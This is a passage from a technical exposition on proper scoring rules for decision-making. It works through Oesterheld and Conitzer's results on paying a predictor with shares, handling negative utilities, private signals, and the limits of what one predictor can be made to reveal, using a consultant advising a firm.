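Othman and Sandholm's payments equal half the Brier payment, minus one half, plus a bonus of 1 for success. Without the bonus, the payment is −(1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure, so an honest predictor expects p² − p, which has a slope of −1 at p = 0. A bonus of b adds b to the slope everywhere, so 1 is the smallest bonus that keeps the expected score from falling as p rises. With a bonus of only 0.5, the expected score would fall until p reached 0.25, and the predictor would prefer an action sure to fail to one with a 20 percent chance of success.

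### When utilities can be negative

Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the quadratic rule assumes that expected utilities are always positive. If some actions have negative expected utility, the rule can reward the predictor for recommending one with a large expected loss.

Suppose utilities run from −1 to 1 and the principal pays S(m, y) = my − m²/2, where m is the reported expected utility of the recommended action and y is the utility that results. If the action's true expected utility is μ, an honest predictor expects a payment of μ²/2. This is 0.125 for an action with expected utility 0.5 but 0.32 for one with expected utility −0.8, so the predictor recommends the harmful action and truthfully reports its expected utility as −0.8.

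F is still convex here, and the predictor still has a strict incentive to report the correct expected utility of whichever action it recommends. The error is that f(m) = m is negative when m is below zero. Holding a negative number of shares is a short sale, which gains value when the project does badly. A predictor who reports −0.8 holds −0.8 shares and therefore has an incentive to make the project fail.

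To repair the rule, the principal can add one share to every holding, so that f(m) = 1 + m. The matching function is F(m) = m + m²/2, and the payment becomes

S(m, y) = (1 + m)y − m²/2.

An honest predictor now expects −0.48 from the action worth −0.8 and 0.625 from the action worth 0.5. The predictor in effect starts with one share and can buy more or sell some back. If its best action is worth −0.8, it pays the principal to take back 0.8 of a share, but it keeps the remaining 0.2, so it still wants to minimize the loss. If the principal does not want to charge the predictor for reporting a negative expected utility, it can add a constant to the payment. Adding 0.5 makes the expected pay (1 + μ)²/2, which is never negative, although the predictor may still owe money after an unexpectedly bad result.

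The same fix works for any range of utilities. The firm's possible results range from −2 million to 8 million, so with m in millions it could use f(m) = m + 2, scaled down to a number of shares the firm can afford.

### A missing condition in Othman and Sandholm's description

Othman and Sandholm also tried to describe all the rules that work for two outcomes, when the payments vary smoothly with the report. Write s₁(p) for the payment after a success and s₀(p) for the payment after a failure. As Oesterheld and Conitzer restate them, the conditions are that success always pays more than failure, s₁(p) > s₀(p), and that the slopes satisfy

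s₁′(p) / s₀′(p) = (p − 1)/p.

To derive the second condition, suppose a predictor believes the chance of success is p and reports r. Their expected score is p · s₁(r) + (1 − p) · s₀(r). If honesty is optimal, the slope of this expression must be zero at r = p, so p · s₁′(p) + (1 − p) · s₀′(p) = 0, which rearranges to the second condition. The slope is also zero at a minimum, so the two conditions can hold even when the honest report is the worst one.

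Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in an appendix that Othman and Sandholm seem to have forgotten a third condition, that s₁ must increase with p. The predictor holds f(p) = s₁(p) − s₀(p) shares, and the slope condition implies that s₁′(p) = (1 − p) · f′(p). The third condition therefore means that the predictor must hold more shares when it reports a higher p.

The following counterexample, worked out here and not taken from either paper, shows that the omission matters. Let the principal pay

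- 2 − p + p²/2 after a success, and
- p²/2 after a failure.

Success always pays more, by 2 − p. The slopes are p − 1 and p, so their ratio is exactly the one required. Yet a predictor who believes p and reports r expects

2p − p²/2 + (r − p)²/2.

The last term is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. If the predictor believes the chance of success is 0.6, it expects 1.02 from reporting honestly, 1.10 from reporting that success is certain, and 1.20 from reporting that success is impossible.

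The share interpretation explains this result. Reporting 0 gives the predictor two shares, while reporting 1 gives it one share and 0.5 in cash. A predictor that expects a share to be worth more than 0.5 therefore reports 0, and one that expects it to be worth less reports 1. The predictor still names the better action, because it always holds at least one share. The honest expected score, 2p − p²/2, rises with p over the whole range, so the rule passes the rising-score test. Passing that test rules out bad recommendations, but only an f that never decreases also makes honest estimates optimal.

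Othman and Sandholm's own rule is sound because its function f(p) = 2p is increasing. The gap affects only designers who rely on the two stated conditions to check a new rule.

### A checklist for choosing F

A principal can choose from many valid functions, which differ in cost, in risk to the predictor and in how strongly they reward precision. It is easier to choose f first, since f is the number of shares, and then calculate F. The steps below do this for the firm, with amounts in millions of dollars.

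1. Find the lowest and highest possible utilities, L and H. For the firm these are −2 and 8. If the principal cannot name a lower limit, it can use an exponential function, such as F(m) = eᵐ, whose slope is positive everywhere. Ehm and colleagues list the corresponding family of penalties for eliciting a mean.

2. Choose the number of shares at the lowest report, f(L). This sets the minimum incentive to recommend the better action. With f(−2) = 0.01, the consultant expects at least $10,000 more for each additional million of expected profit. Starting from zero is permissible, but then the consultant has little to gain by choosing carefully between two poor projects.

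3. Decide where f should rise. A steeper rise means a larger penalty for misreporting in that range, because more shares change hands there. If the firm lets f rise evenly by 0.001 per million, from 0.01 to 0.02, an error of 1 million in the estimate costs the consultant only $500. If the firm mainly needs to know where the value lies between 3 and 4 million, it can put the whole rise in that range. Overstating the factory's value by half a million then costs $1,250, compared with $125 under the even rise. The drawback is that f is flat elsewhere, so the firm no longer learns the exact value of a project worth less than 3 million or more than 4 million.

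4. Calculate F as the area under f, starting from L. With the even rise, F(m) = 0.01(m + 2) + 0.0005(m + 2)². An honest consultant expects $70,125 for recommending the factory and $62,500 for the product.

5. Check the largest and smallest payments. The largest is F(H). The smallest occurs when the predictor reports H and the result is L, and the gap between the two is f(H) × (H − L), the largest possible holding times the range of utilities. Here the gap is 0.02 × 10 million, or $200,000, and payments run from −$50,000 to $150,000. Stronger incentives for precision widen this gap. To raise the penalty for a 1-million error from $500 to $5,000 with an even rise, the firm would need a top holding of 0.11 shares and a gap of $1.1 million.

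6. Add a constant if the predictor cannot or will not pay after a bad result. An extra $50,000 makes every payment in the example zero or more. A consultant who recommends the factory and values it at 3.5 million then receives $34,875 if it loses 2 million, $112,375 if it gains 3 million and $189,875 if it gains 8 million. The constant must not depend on the report or the result. Simply cancelling negative payments would bring back the fault of the profit bonus, because the consultant would no longer bear the full loss.

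7. Test the finished formula with a few beliefs, including some near L and H. Compare the expected pay for the honest report with the pay for a worse action, for an exaggerated estimate and for an understated one. The sign error with negative utilities shows up as soon as the test includes a harmful action, and the error of a decreasing f shows up in any comparison between an honest estimate and a false one.

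## When the principal learns something private before acting

The formula S(m, y) applies when the principal learns nothing between receiving the advice and acting on it. Now suppose the firm has ordered a confidential customer survey, which will show either strong or weak demand, and will choose a project only after reading it. The consultant has to give advice beforehand and won't see the survey.

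The consultant puts the chance of a strong survey result at 60 percent. They expect the factory to earn 3.5 million whatever the result, and the product to earn 5 million after a strong result and break even after a weak one. Before the survey, the product's expected profit is 0.6 × 5 = 3 million, so a consultant who could name only one project would name the factory. If they can name one for each result, they will name the product after a strong result and the factory after a weak one. This raises the firm's expected profit from 3.5 million to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.4 million.

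Oesterheld and Conitzer build this possibility into their model. The principal will observe a signal e, which has finitely many possible values, and the predictor hands in three things:

- a recommended action for each signal,
- a forecast Q, which gives the probability of each signal, and
- a number m_e for each signal, from which the principal can work out the expected utility of the action recommended for it.

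The principal then sees the signal, takes the action recommended for that signal and obtains a utility y. The payment can depend on the report, e and y. A recommendation is honest if, for every signal, it names an action the predictor believes is best given that signal.

The payment depends on e, so the signal can stay private only until the firm pays the consultant. The consultant will want a way to check the survey result afterwards, such as a copy held by an auditor, because a firm that could misstate the result could choose the lower payment.

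### Shares that pay after only one signal

In place of the basic model's fixed share, the principal gives the predictor c_e shares that pay only if signal e occurs, in which case the payment is c_e · y. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these Arrow–Debreu shares. Arrow–Debreu securities, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, pay a fixed sum in one state of the world and nothing in any other.

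Suppose the consultant holds 0.01 shares that pay only after a strong survey. The consultant expects 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000 from recommending the product in that case, and 0.6 × $35,000 = $21,000 from recommending the factory. These shares give the consultant no reason to think carefully about a weak survey, so the firm must add shares that pay in that case too. The two holdings can differ in size because the consultant can't affect the survey's result. But within each case, the number of shares must be the same whichever project the consultant recommends.

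### Weighting each value by the signal's probability

Let q(e) be the probability that the predictor really gives to signal e, and v_e the expected utility that it believes the recommended action will have if e occurs. A share that pays only after e is then worth

μ_e = q(e) · v_e

to the predictor. For the product after a strong survey, this is 0.6 × 5 = 3 million. The principal asks for this probability-weighted value, and m_e is the predictor's report of it. Since the predictor also reports Q(e), the principal can recover the ordinary expected utility by dividing m_e by Q(e).

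Betting markets recover conditional probabilities by the same division. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) considers a trader who gives up a fraction of a unit of "pays $1 if B" for one unit of "pays $1 if A and B". The trade is worthwhile if that fraction is smaller than the probability of A given B, and it involves no bet on whether B will happen.

The reason for the weighting is mathematical. Suppose a report gives the predictor f_e shares that pay after signal e, along with h_e securities that each pay 1 after e regardless of how the project turns out, all for a total price g. The predictor expects to earn

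Σ (f_e · μ_e + h_e · q(e)) − g.

The expected pay is linear in the beliefs μ_e and q(e), because the report fixes the number that multiplies each one. If we used q(e) and v_e instead, the first term would be f_e · q(e) · v_e, which is not linear because it multiplies two beliefs together.

Each report's expected score is a linear function of the beliefs, so the general theorem of Frongillo and Kash applies. Under a proper rule, the honest expected score is the maximum of these functions at each belief, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The proper rules therefore come from convex functions F of all the q(e) and μ_e together, just as the rules for one known situation come from convex functions of μ. The number of shares must again be nonnegative, but the number of securities can be negative, since the recommendation cannot change which signal occurs.

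### A rule for the signal, the actions and their values

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Example 4 is the simplest rule of this kind that strictly elicits both the signal forecast and the weighted values. It pays

S = Q(e) + m_e · y − ½ Σ (Q(i)² + m_i²),

where e is the signal that occurred and the sum runs over every possible signal i. To check that the rule is proper, we average over the signals and outcomes and complete the squares. The expected score is

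½ Σ (q(i)² + μ_i²) − ½ Σ (Q(i) − q(i))² − ½ Σ (m_i − μ_i)².

The last two sums are penalties for a false forecast of the signal and for false values, and both are zero if the report is honest. The predictor can affect the first sum only through the actions it recommends, because the probabilities q(i) don't depend on them. If utilities are never negative, each μ_i²/2 is largest when the predictor recommends the best action for signal i, and it is strictly smaller for a worse action whenever q(i) is positive. An honest report therefore maximizes the expected score.

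If utilities can be negative, the rule needs extra shares, as the one-signal rule does, and it needs enough of them for every signal. The principal can also avoid negative values by measuring utility from the worst possible result.

The forecast part is half of the Brier rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer gave earlier in their paper, though they write that it is exactly that rule. The halved rule is still proper, but it penalizes errors about the signal half as much.

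### The survey example in numbers

The firm's utility rises linearly with profit, from 0 for a loss of 2 million to 1 for a profit of 8 million, which keeps utilities non-negative. The factory then has an expected utility of 0.55 after either survey result. The product has an expected utility of 0.7 after a strong result and 0.2 after a weak one.

An honest consultant recommends the product after a strong survey and the factory after a weak one. They report probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and weighted values of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. Their expected score is

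½ × (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.1764 + 0.0484) = 0.3724.

After a strong survey, the formula gives 0.2276 + 0.42y points, which is 0.2276 if the product loses money and 0.6476 if it succeeds. After a weak survey, it gives 0.0276 + 0.22y points, or between 0.0276 and 0.2476. The table shows the consultant's expected pay for this and other reports if the firm pays $100,000 per point.

| Report | Expected pay | Loss |
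|---|---|---|
| Honest | $37,240 | – |
| Factory after a strong survey, with its true weighted value of 0.33 | $33,865 | $3,375 |
| Factory after a strong survey, with the product's value of 0.42 | $33,460 | $3,780 |
| Product after a weak survey, with its true weighted value of 0.08 | $35,140 | $2,100 |
| Honest advice and weighted values, but even odds for the survey | $36,240 | $1,000 |
| Honest advice and ordinary expected utilities, but even odds for the survey | $35,844 | $1,396 |

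The last two rows differ because the weighted values include the probabilities. If the consultant claims even odds and leaves the weighted values at 0.42 and 0.22, the firm will divide by 0.5 and conclude that the product is worth 0.84 after a strong survey. For the firm to get the correct 0.7, the consultant must change the weighted value to 0.35, and the formula then penalises that number as well.

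A principal who uses this formula but forgets the weighting can be misled. In the example, if the firm asks for the product's expected utility after a strong survey, the consultant would maximise their pay by entering 0.42 instead of 0.7. The firm would then infer an expected profit of 2.2 million, when the consultant expects 5 million.

### Prices for several assets at once

We can again read the payment as a purchase. The consultant buys 0.6 securities that pay after a strong survey and 0.4 that pay after a weak one, along with 0.42 and 0.22 of the corresponding shares. Each asset's price starts at zero and rises in step with the number held. Together these assets are worth 0.7448 to the consultant and cost 0.3724, leaving 0.3724, the expected score for an honest report.

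With one kind of share, the principal only had to ensure that the price never fell as the predictor bought more. With several assets, the total price must also not depend on the order in which the predictor buys them. Suppose the price of "strong" shares equals the total number of strong and weak shares held, while the price of "weak" shares equals the number of weak shares held. The predictor could buy one strong share for 0.5 and then one weak share for 0.5. The weak share raises the price of strong shares, so the predictor could sell the strong share for 1.5 and then the weak one for 0.5, making a sure profit of 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition, cyclic monotonicity, rules out prices that allow such loops. Example 4 satisfies it because each price depends only on the holding of that asset.

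More complicated rules can link the cases without creating such a loop. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the predictor gets one share for every signal, plus an extra share for the signal with the highest reported weighted value. The consultant would get the extra share for the strong survey, where it is worth 0.42 to them, and would do worse if their reports moved it to the weak survey, where it is worth 0.22. This rule elicits the best actions and which case contributes most to the firm's expected utility, but it does not elicit exact values.

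### Why the principal can elicit the whole signal forecast

Unlike the outcome, the signal does not depend on the recommendation. The survey is equally likely to be strong whether the consultant recommends the factory or the product, so the forecast Q is an ordinary forecast of an event the forecaster cannot affect. Any strictly proper scoring rule for forecasts will elicit all of Q, however many values the signal can take.

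An honest consultant still earns more when the survey is easy to predict. The forecast part of Example 4 has an expected score of 0.41 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.26 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. But the consultant gets the higher expected score only if they really believe the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and no recommendation will change their beliefs about the survey.

The principal can also elicit the signal forecast without the values. A fixed number of shares for each signal, plus the Brier rule for Q, strictly elicits the forecast and the best action for every signal that the predictor considers possible. This may be enough for a firm that wants to know how likely it is to launch the product but doesn't need a profit estimate.

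All of this assumes that the predictor cannot influence the signal. If the consultant could affect the survey's answers, the forecast part of their pay would reward them for making the result more predictable. The firm should also choose the survey before it hears the advice. Otherwise, the forecast part of the pay would give the consultant a reason to favour a survey whose result they already know, even though they would expect it to add no information.

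### Unlikely and impossible signals

The predictor weights each payment by the chance of receiving it, so its incentives are weaker for unlikely signals. Under Example 4 the incentives weaken especially fast, because the number of shares also shrinks with the probability. If the consultant reports Q honestly but misstates the expected utility after signal e by d, they lose ½q(e)²d². For a signal with 10 percent probability, this loss is a hundredth of what it would be if the signal were certain.

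A principal who cares about unlikely signals can instead ask for the ordinary expected utility w_e and apply the one-signal rule separately in each case:

S = Q(e) − ½ Σ Q(i)² + w_e · y − ½w_e².

The same mistake now lowers the predictor's expected score by ½q(e)d², ten times as much as before at a probability of 10 percent. This rule is also proper for non-negative utilities, and its expected score is still linear in q(e) and μ_e, even though the predictor reports w_e. The stronger incentive requires the predictor to hold more shares after each signal, so the payment varies more with the project's result.

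Neither rule helps with a signal that the predictor gives probability zero. Suppose the survey could also come back inconclusive, but the consultant is certain it won't. They then expect the same pay whatever project they name for that case and however many shares the firm attaches to it, because any finite payment multiplied by zero is zero. The weighted value is also zero for every project, so an honest m_e contains no information about what the project would earn, and dividing it by Q(e) gives 0/0.

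The firm can learn that the consultant considers an inconclusive survey impossible, because Example 4 penalises a positive Q(e). But it cannot strictly elicit the best project for that case or the project's expected utility, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition of strict elicitation for the values covers only signals with positive probability.

This matters if the consultant is wrong and the survey comes back inconclusive, because the firm then has a recommendation that the consultant had no financial reason to think about. If the firm can disclose the result, it would do better to ask again and pay by the basic rule, S(m, y), since the consultant would then know which case they are in.

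## Why one predictor cannot be made to reveal more

Share-based rules can strictly elicit the best action and its expected utility, along with the probabilities of any signal the principal will see. A firm might also want to know what the rejected projects would have earned, or how risky the chosen project is. If the firm always takes the project that looks best, then, apart from some edge cases, no payment formula gives a single predictor a strict incentive to reveal either. The firm cannot score forecasts for the rejected projects, and any reward for describing the chosen project's risk also affects which project the predictor wants to recommend.

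### Forecasts for the rejected actions

Othman and Sandholm prove in their Theorem 1 that no scoring rule can be strictly proper for the whole report when a predictor forecasts every action and the principal chooses deterministically, meaning that the same report always leads to the same action.

The proof makes precise the earlier point about two consultants who disagree only about the product. Let Q be the belief that the factory is worth 3.5 million and the product 3 million. Let Q′ be a belief with the same outcome probabilities for the factory, but under which the product is certain to lose 2 million. Write V(Q, R) for the expected score of a predictor who believes Q and reports R. The firm enlarges the factory whether it receives Q or Q′, and the two beliefs agree about what will happen then. Therefore

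V(Q, Q) = V(Q′, Q) and V(Q, Q′) = V(Q′, Q′).

A strictly proper rule would have to satisfy both V(Q, Q) > V(Q, Q′) and V(Q′, Q′) > V(Q′, Q). But substituting the two equalities into the second inequality gives V(Q, Q′) > V(Q, Q), which contradicts the first inequality.

Such a pair of beliefs exists under every deterministic way of choosing, because each of the finitely many actions has infinitely many possible forecasts. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to decision markets in which the principal chooses at random but sometimes gives an action zero probability.

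The firm still learns something about the product. Suppose it pays by the quadratic rule, adjusted for negative utilities, and takes the project with the higher forecast. If the consultant forecasts more than 3.5 million for the product, the firm launches it and the consultant expects to earn less. Any forecast below 3.5 million leaves the consultant's pay unchanged. The firm can therefore infer that the consultant thinks the product is worth no more than the factory, but not whether it would earn 3.4 million or lose 2 million. That difference matters to a firm that needs a fallback if it cannot get planning permission for the factory.

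### When a third action affects the choice between two others

Some principals do not simply take the action with the highest expected utility. Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 4 concerns principals who violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a choice between two actions not depend on the forecast for a third. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that every decision rule that violates this requirement encourages misreporting.

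Suppose the firm also considers opening a branch overseas. If the forecast for the branch is terrible, the board becomes cautious and enlarges the factory. If the forecast is merely poor, the board launches the product. The board never opens the branch, and the forecasts for the factory and the product are the same in both cases.

Let A be the consultant's expected score from the report that leads to the factory, and B the expected score from the report that leads to the product. Whether the consultant believes the branch would be terrible or merely poor, it expects A if it calls the branch terrible and B if it calls it merely poor. If A and B differ, a consultant whose honest report has the lower expected score gains by lying. If they are equal, a consultant with either belief has no reason to lead the board to the project the board would have chosen on honest advice.

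A principal who always maximises expected utility and breaks ties in a fixed way avoids this problem. The comparison between the factory and the product then depends only on the forecasts for those two projects.

### Two actions with the same expected utility

Now consider the action that the principal does take. Suppose there is no private signal, and the three possible outcomes give the principal utilities of 0, 50 and 100. A safe action yields 50 for certain, and a gamble yields 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both have an expected utility of 50, but a principal that has to plan ahead would like to know which one it is about to take.

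Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3.1 shows that a proper scoring rule cannot give the predictor a strict incentive to reveal more about the recommended action's outcome distribution than its expected utility. Suppose the predictor believes that this distribution is P. If it reports a different distribution R with the same expected utility, its expected score is the same as if it had reported P. This holds when the expected utility lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible utilities and R gives positive probability to every outcome that is possible under P.

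The proof has four steps. Write G(P) for the honest expected score of an action with outcome distribution P.

**The honest expected score is convex.** If every action had the distribution P, any recommendation would be honest, so a proper rule must give the forecast P at least as high an expected score as any other forecast. G(P) is therefore the highest expected score that any forecast can earn when P is true. Each forecast's expected score is linear in P, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. For example, a blend that yields 0, 50 and 100 with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent is halfway between the safe action and the even gamble, so its honest expected score cannot exceed the average of theirs.

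**A worse action never has a higher honest expected score.** This is again the rising-score condition, which holds for the same reason with more than two outcomes. The condition does not directly compare the safe action with the even gamble, because recommending either is honest when they tie for best.

**Actions with equal expected utilities have equal honest expected scores.** To compare the gamble with the safe action, we vary the gamble's chance of yielding 100. Below 50 percent, the gamble is worse than the safe action, so its score cannot be higher, and above 50 percent it is better, so its score cannot be lower. If the gamble's score is continuous at 50 percent, it must equal the safe action's score there.

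Convexity guarantees the continuity, and there is also a direct reason for it. Suppose the honest expected score jumped from 8 to 10 when the chance reached 50 percent. Reporting 50 percent fixes two payments, one for each result, which average 10 if the chance is exactly 50 percent. They average almost the same if the chance is a tiny bit lower, so a predictor just below the jump would report 50 percent instead of the truth. (Oesterheld and Conitzer's continuity lemma covers only distributions that give every outcome a positive probability, which these gambles do not, but the same reasoning works for the gambles.)

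The comparison works for any distribution with an expected utility μ strictly between 0 and 100. The distribution's honest expected score must equal that of a gamble that yields 100 with probability μ/100. This result, Oesterheld and Conitzer's Lemma B.3, lets us write the honest expected score as F(μ).

**Misreporting the distribution does not lower the predictor's expected score.** Suppose the predictor reports the blend. Let A be its expected score if the safe action's distribution is true, and B its expected score if the even gamble's is true. The blend is half of each, so the expected score when the blend itself is true is the average of A and B. By the previous step, this average is F(50). Neither A nor B can exceed F(50), because an honest forecast would have an expected score of F(50) in each case. Both must therefore equal F(50).

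A predictor who is certain of 50, or one who believes in the even gamble, can thus report the blend without lowering its expected score. The predictor who is certain of 50 could also report probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 percent, since that distribution is 2 percent safe action and 98 percent even gamble. In general, if a false report R gives positive probability to every outcome that the true distribution P does, we can write R as a small portion of P plus a remainder with the same expected utility, and then repeat the argument.

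### Why a bonus for describing the risk backfires

Adding a reward for accuracy on top of a share can lead the predictor to recommend a worse action. Suppose the share pays $100 per point of utility, and the principal adds a bonus of $200 times the Brier score of the forecast. The predictor now has a strict incentive to forecast honestly for whatever it recommends, but the bonus is worth $200 for the safe action and only about $100 for a gamble with a 50.5 percent chance of yielding 100. The predictor will therefore choose the safe action, even though the gamble is worth half a point more to the principal.

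The principal could try to design the bonus so that the safe action and the even gamble earn the same amount. For example, it could ask only for the probability of the middle outcome, 50, and score the answer with the Brier rule. The honest answers are 100 percent for the safe action and 0 percent for the gamble, and both earn the full $200. Giving the other action's answer would lower the predictor's expected pay by $400.

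This bonus distinguishes the two actions without favouring either, but it penalises actions in between. An honest forecast for the blend earns only a $100 bonus, because the middle outcome has a 50 percent chance. The table compares the safe action with a slightly improved gamble and a slightly improved blend.

| Action (chances of 0, 50 and 100) | Expected utility | Share alone | Share and Brier bonus | Share and bonus for the middle outcome |
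|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action (0%, 100%, 0%) | 50 | $5,000 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Improved gamble (49.5%, 0%, 50.5%) | 50.5 | $5,050 | $5,150 | $5,250 |
| Improved blend (24.5%, 50%, 25.5%) | 50.5 | $5,050 | $5,125 | $5,150 |

With the share alone, the predictor prefers both improved actions to the safe one. With the Brier bonus, it prefers the safe action to both. With the bonus for the middle outcome, it prefers the improved gamble to the safe action, and the safe action to the improved blend.

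No other design avoids this. If misdescribing the safe action or the gamble as the blend lowers the predictor's expected score, then the blend's honest expected score must be lower than the average of the honest expected scores for the safe action and the gamble. At least one of those two therefore scores higher than the blend, and the predictor will choose it over a slightly improved blend.

The harm can be small, however. With three outcomes, the honest Brier score lies between 1/3 and 1, so the $200 bonus can differ by at most about $133 between actions. Since the share pays $100 per point, the predictor will give up at most 1.33 points of the principal's expected utility for the bonus. A bonus of $20 lowers this limit to 0.13 points, but then a predictor who reports the blend instead of the safe action loses only $7.50. Theorem 3.1 rules out a strict incentive for the full forecast with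 no loss to the principal, but some principals may accept a small loss.

A principal who values predictability might lose nothing. If the Brier bonus, relative to the predictor's share, matches what being able to plan is worth to the firm, then the predictor's favourite action is also the firm's. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that if a strictly convex function of the outcome distribution represents the principal's preferences, some rule strictly elicits both the best action and its full forecast.

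Chen and colleagues left open which preferences can be represented by a strictly convex function, and whether any rule could strictly elicit the full forecast for preferences that cannot. Theorem 3.1 resolves both questions for principals who maximise expected utility and face three or more possible outcomes. Any convex function that ranks actions as these principals do must be constant across distributions with the same expected utility, except possibly at the extremes, so it cannot be strictly convex. No other kind of rule can strictly elicit the full forecast for them either.

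### Outcomes of equal value must pay the same

The same reasoning restricts how payments can depend on the outcome itself. Suppose selling mainly at home and selling mainly abroad are each worth 50 points to the firm. The firm would like to know which to expect so that it can hire the right staff. It might pay a consultant who forecasts mostly foreign sales a little more if sales do turn out to be mostly foreign.

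Oesterheld and Conitzer's Lemma 3.2 shows that a proper scoring rule cannot elicit more than the best action and its expected utility. If a report gives positive probability to two outcomes with the same utility, and the report's expected utility is neither the highest nor the lowest possible, the rule must pay the predictor the same amount for either outcome.

Take a report R that has an expected utility of 40 and gives positive probability to home sales, foreign sales and an outcome worth 0. Now imagine two consultants. One believes there is an 80 percent chance of home sales and a 20 percent chance of the outcome worth 0. The other believes the same, but with foreign sales in place of home sales. Each belief has an expected utility of 40, so each consultant expects F(40) from an honest report. By Theorem 3.1, each would also expect F(40) from reporting R. Therefore

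0.8 × s(R, home) + 0.2 × s(R, zero) = 0.8 × s(R, foreign) + 0.2 × s(R, zero),

and the payments for home and foreign sales must be equal.

The proof works for any two outcomes of equal value. If they are worth more than the reported expected utility, we combine each with an outcome worth less than it. If they are worth less, we combine each with an outcome worth more than it. If they are worth exactly the reported expected utility, we compare a consultant who is certain of one outcome with a consultant who is certain of the other.

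### Why every proper rule is a sale of shares

Since neither the rest of the forecast nor the kind of outcome can earn the predictor anything extra, Oesterheld and Conitzer then study payments s(m, y) that depend only on the reported expected utility m and the utility y that the principal obtains. They show in Lemma 4.1 that, for each report, the payment must be a straight-line function of y with a nonnegative slope.

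Suppose the predictor reports m = 60. Consider two actions that are each worth 60 points:

- The first yields 0 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.
- The second yields 50 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2.

The honest report is 60 in both cases, and the honest expected score is F(60), so

0.4 × s(60, 0) + 0.6 × s(60, 100) = 0.8 × s(60, 50) + 0.2 × s(60, 100).

Subtracting 0.2 × s(60, 100) from both sides and dividing by 0.8 shows that s(60, 50) is the average of s(60, 0) and s(60, 100), so the three payments lie on a straight line. The same method works for other reports and any three levels of utility, because we can always build two actions whose expected utility equals the report and that differ only in that one replaces the middle level with a mix of the lower and higher levels that has the same average.

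This rules out many familiar contracts. A payment that rises with profit but never falls below zero has a bend in it, and so does a bonus for reaching a sales target. If the payment bends upwards, the predictor gains by choosing a riskier action with the same expected utility, and if it bends downwards, a safer one. The predictor will even choose such an action over one with slightly higher expected utility.

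The slope cannot be negative because the predictor would then hold a short position in the project and gain from recommending a worse action.

The general formula for S follows from two requirements. A predictor that honestly reports m expects F(m), so the straight line must have height F(m) at y = m. Its slope is the number of shares, f(m). An honest report must also be at least as good as any other, so every such line must stay on or below F, which makes F convex and f a subgradient of F. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the same conclusion by combining Lemma 4.1 with the general theorem of Frongillo and Kash. Edge cases aside, every proper rule therefore gives or sells the predictor shares, at prices that never fall as it buys more.

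The payment can still depend on the rest of the forecast, as long as the expected payment does not. For example, a predictor who values a share at exactly its price expects to earn the same whether or not it buys the share. The principal could sell the share only to predictors who forecast a risky result. The final payment would depend on the forecast, but the predictor would have no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

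Private signals create more room for this. One of Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules gives an extra share for the signal with the highest weighted value. If two signals tie, the principal can choose the one with the more uncertain forecast. If the firm's survey is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the recommended project is worth the same in both cases, the consultant's forecasts would then determine which result brings the larger holding. But the extra share is worth the same to the consultant either way, so they gain nothing on average by forecasting honestly.

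### The difference between no reason to lie and a reason to be honest

These results do not show that a predictor will lie about probabilities or the variance of the outcome. Under a fixed share, for example, the predictor's pay does not depend on its forecast, so an honest forecast is as good as any other. The predictor also gains nothing by lying about the rejected actions. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) calls this kind of honesty "weakly incentivized" in a related scheme with several predictors, where forecasts for untaken actions do not affect the score.

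Short summaries can obscure this distinction. Lovén and colleagues write that, when reports drive the decision, only the recommended action's expected utility is "truthfully elicitable". If this means that no report scores better than an honest one, a proper rule can elicit the whole forecast. If it means that every false report lowers the predictor's expected score, the statement is closer to Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, but it omits the best action itself. Hudson's abstract describes a conflict of interest that prevents a principal with one predictor from deterministically selecting the action it prefers. The body of the paper shows that the theorem applies to symmetric scoring rules. Giving the predictor a share of the principal's utility is not a symmetric rule, and it leads the principal to the best action.

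A predictor who is indifferent may tell the truth out of habit or professional pride, or submit a rough guess to save time. But even a very small outside interest could lead it to lie. Suppose the consultant recommends the riskier project, which has the same expected profit as the factory but loses money 45 percent of the time. If they want the firm's bank to approve a loan, they could attach the factory's forecast, which shows only a 20 percent chance of a loss, without lowering their expected pay under the scoring rule.

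The firm can use the expected profit, which the rule does strictly elicit, to bound its risk of a loss. If the only possible results are −2, 3 and 8 million and the expected profit is 3.5 million, the chance of a loss cannot exceed 45 percent, whatever forecast the consultant attaches. If the firm could survive that risk, it does not need to rely on the rest of the forecast. Otherwise, it needs another source of information about the risk.

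Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their proof assumes a single scale of reward. They imagine a predictor with two scores that uses the second only to break ties in the first. The principal could use a share as the first score and the Brier rule as the second. The predictor would then recommend the best action to make its share more valuable, and forecast that action's outcomes honestly to improve its Brier score. A cash bonus cannot serve as the second score, because the predictor would accept a slightly less valuable share in return for a larger bonus.

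## Exceptions: extreme cases and restricted predictions

Theorem 3.1 rules out a strict incentive to reveal more about the recommended action than its expected utility. It covers only false forecasts that give positive probability to every outcome the predictor considers possible, and only expected utilities strictly between the lowest and highest possible utilities. It also assumes that the predictor may hold any beliefs, has a single scale of reward, and knows the utility function whose expected value the principal maximises. When one of these conditions fails, the principal can sometimes elicit more.

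### Outcomes that the forecast calls impossible

The last step of the proof requires the false forecast to be a blend of the true distribution and another distribution. This fails if the consultant believes there is a 20 percent chance of a loss but reports a zero chance, because every blend containing the true distribution gives a loss some probability.

The principal can therefore charge a fine when something happens that the forecast called impossible. Suppose the firm pays by any proper rule and deducts $50,000 in that case. An honest consultant never expects to pay the fine, so their expected score is unchanged, and no other report earns more than it did before. The rule is still proper. (This construction is worked out here.)

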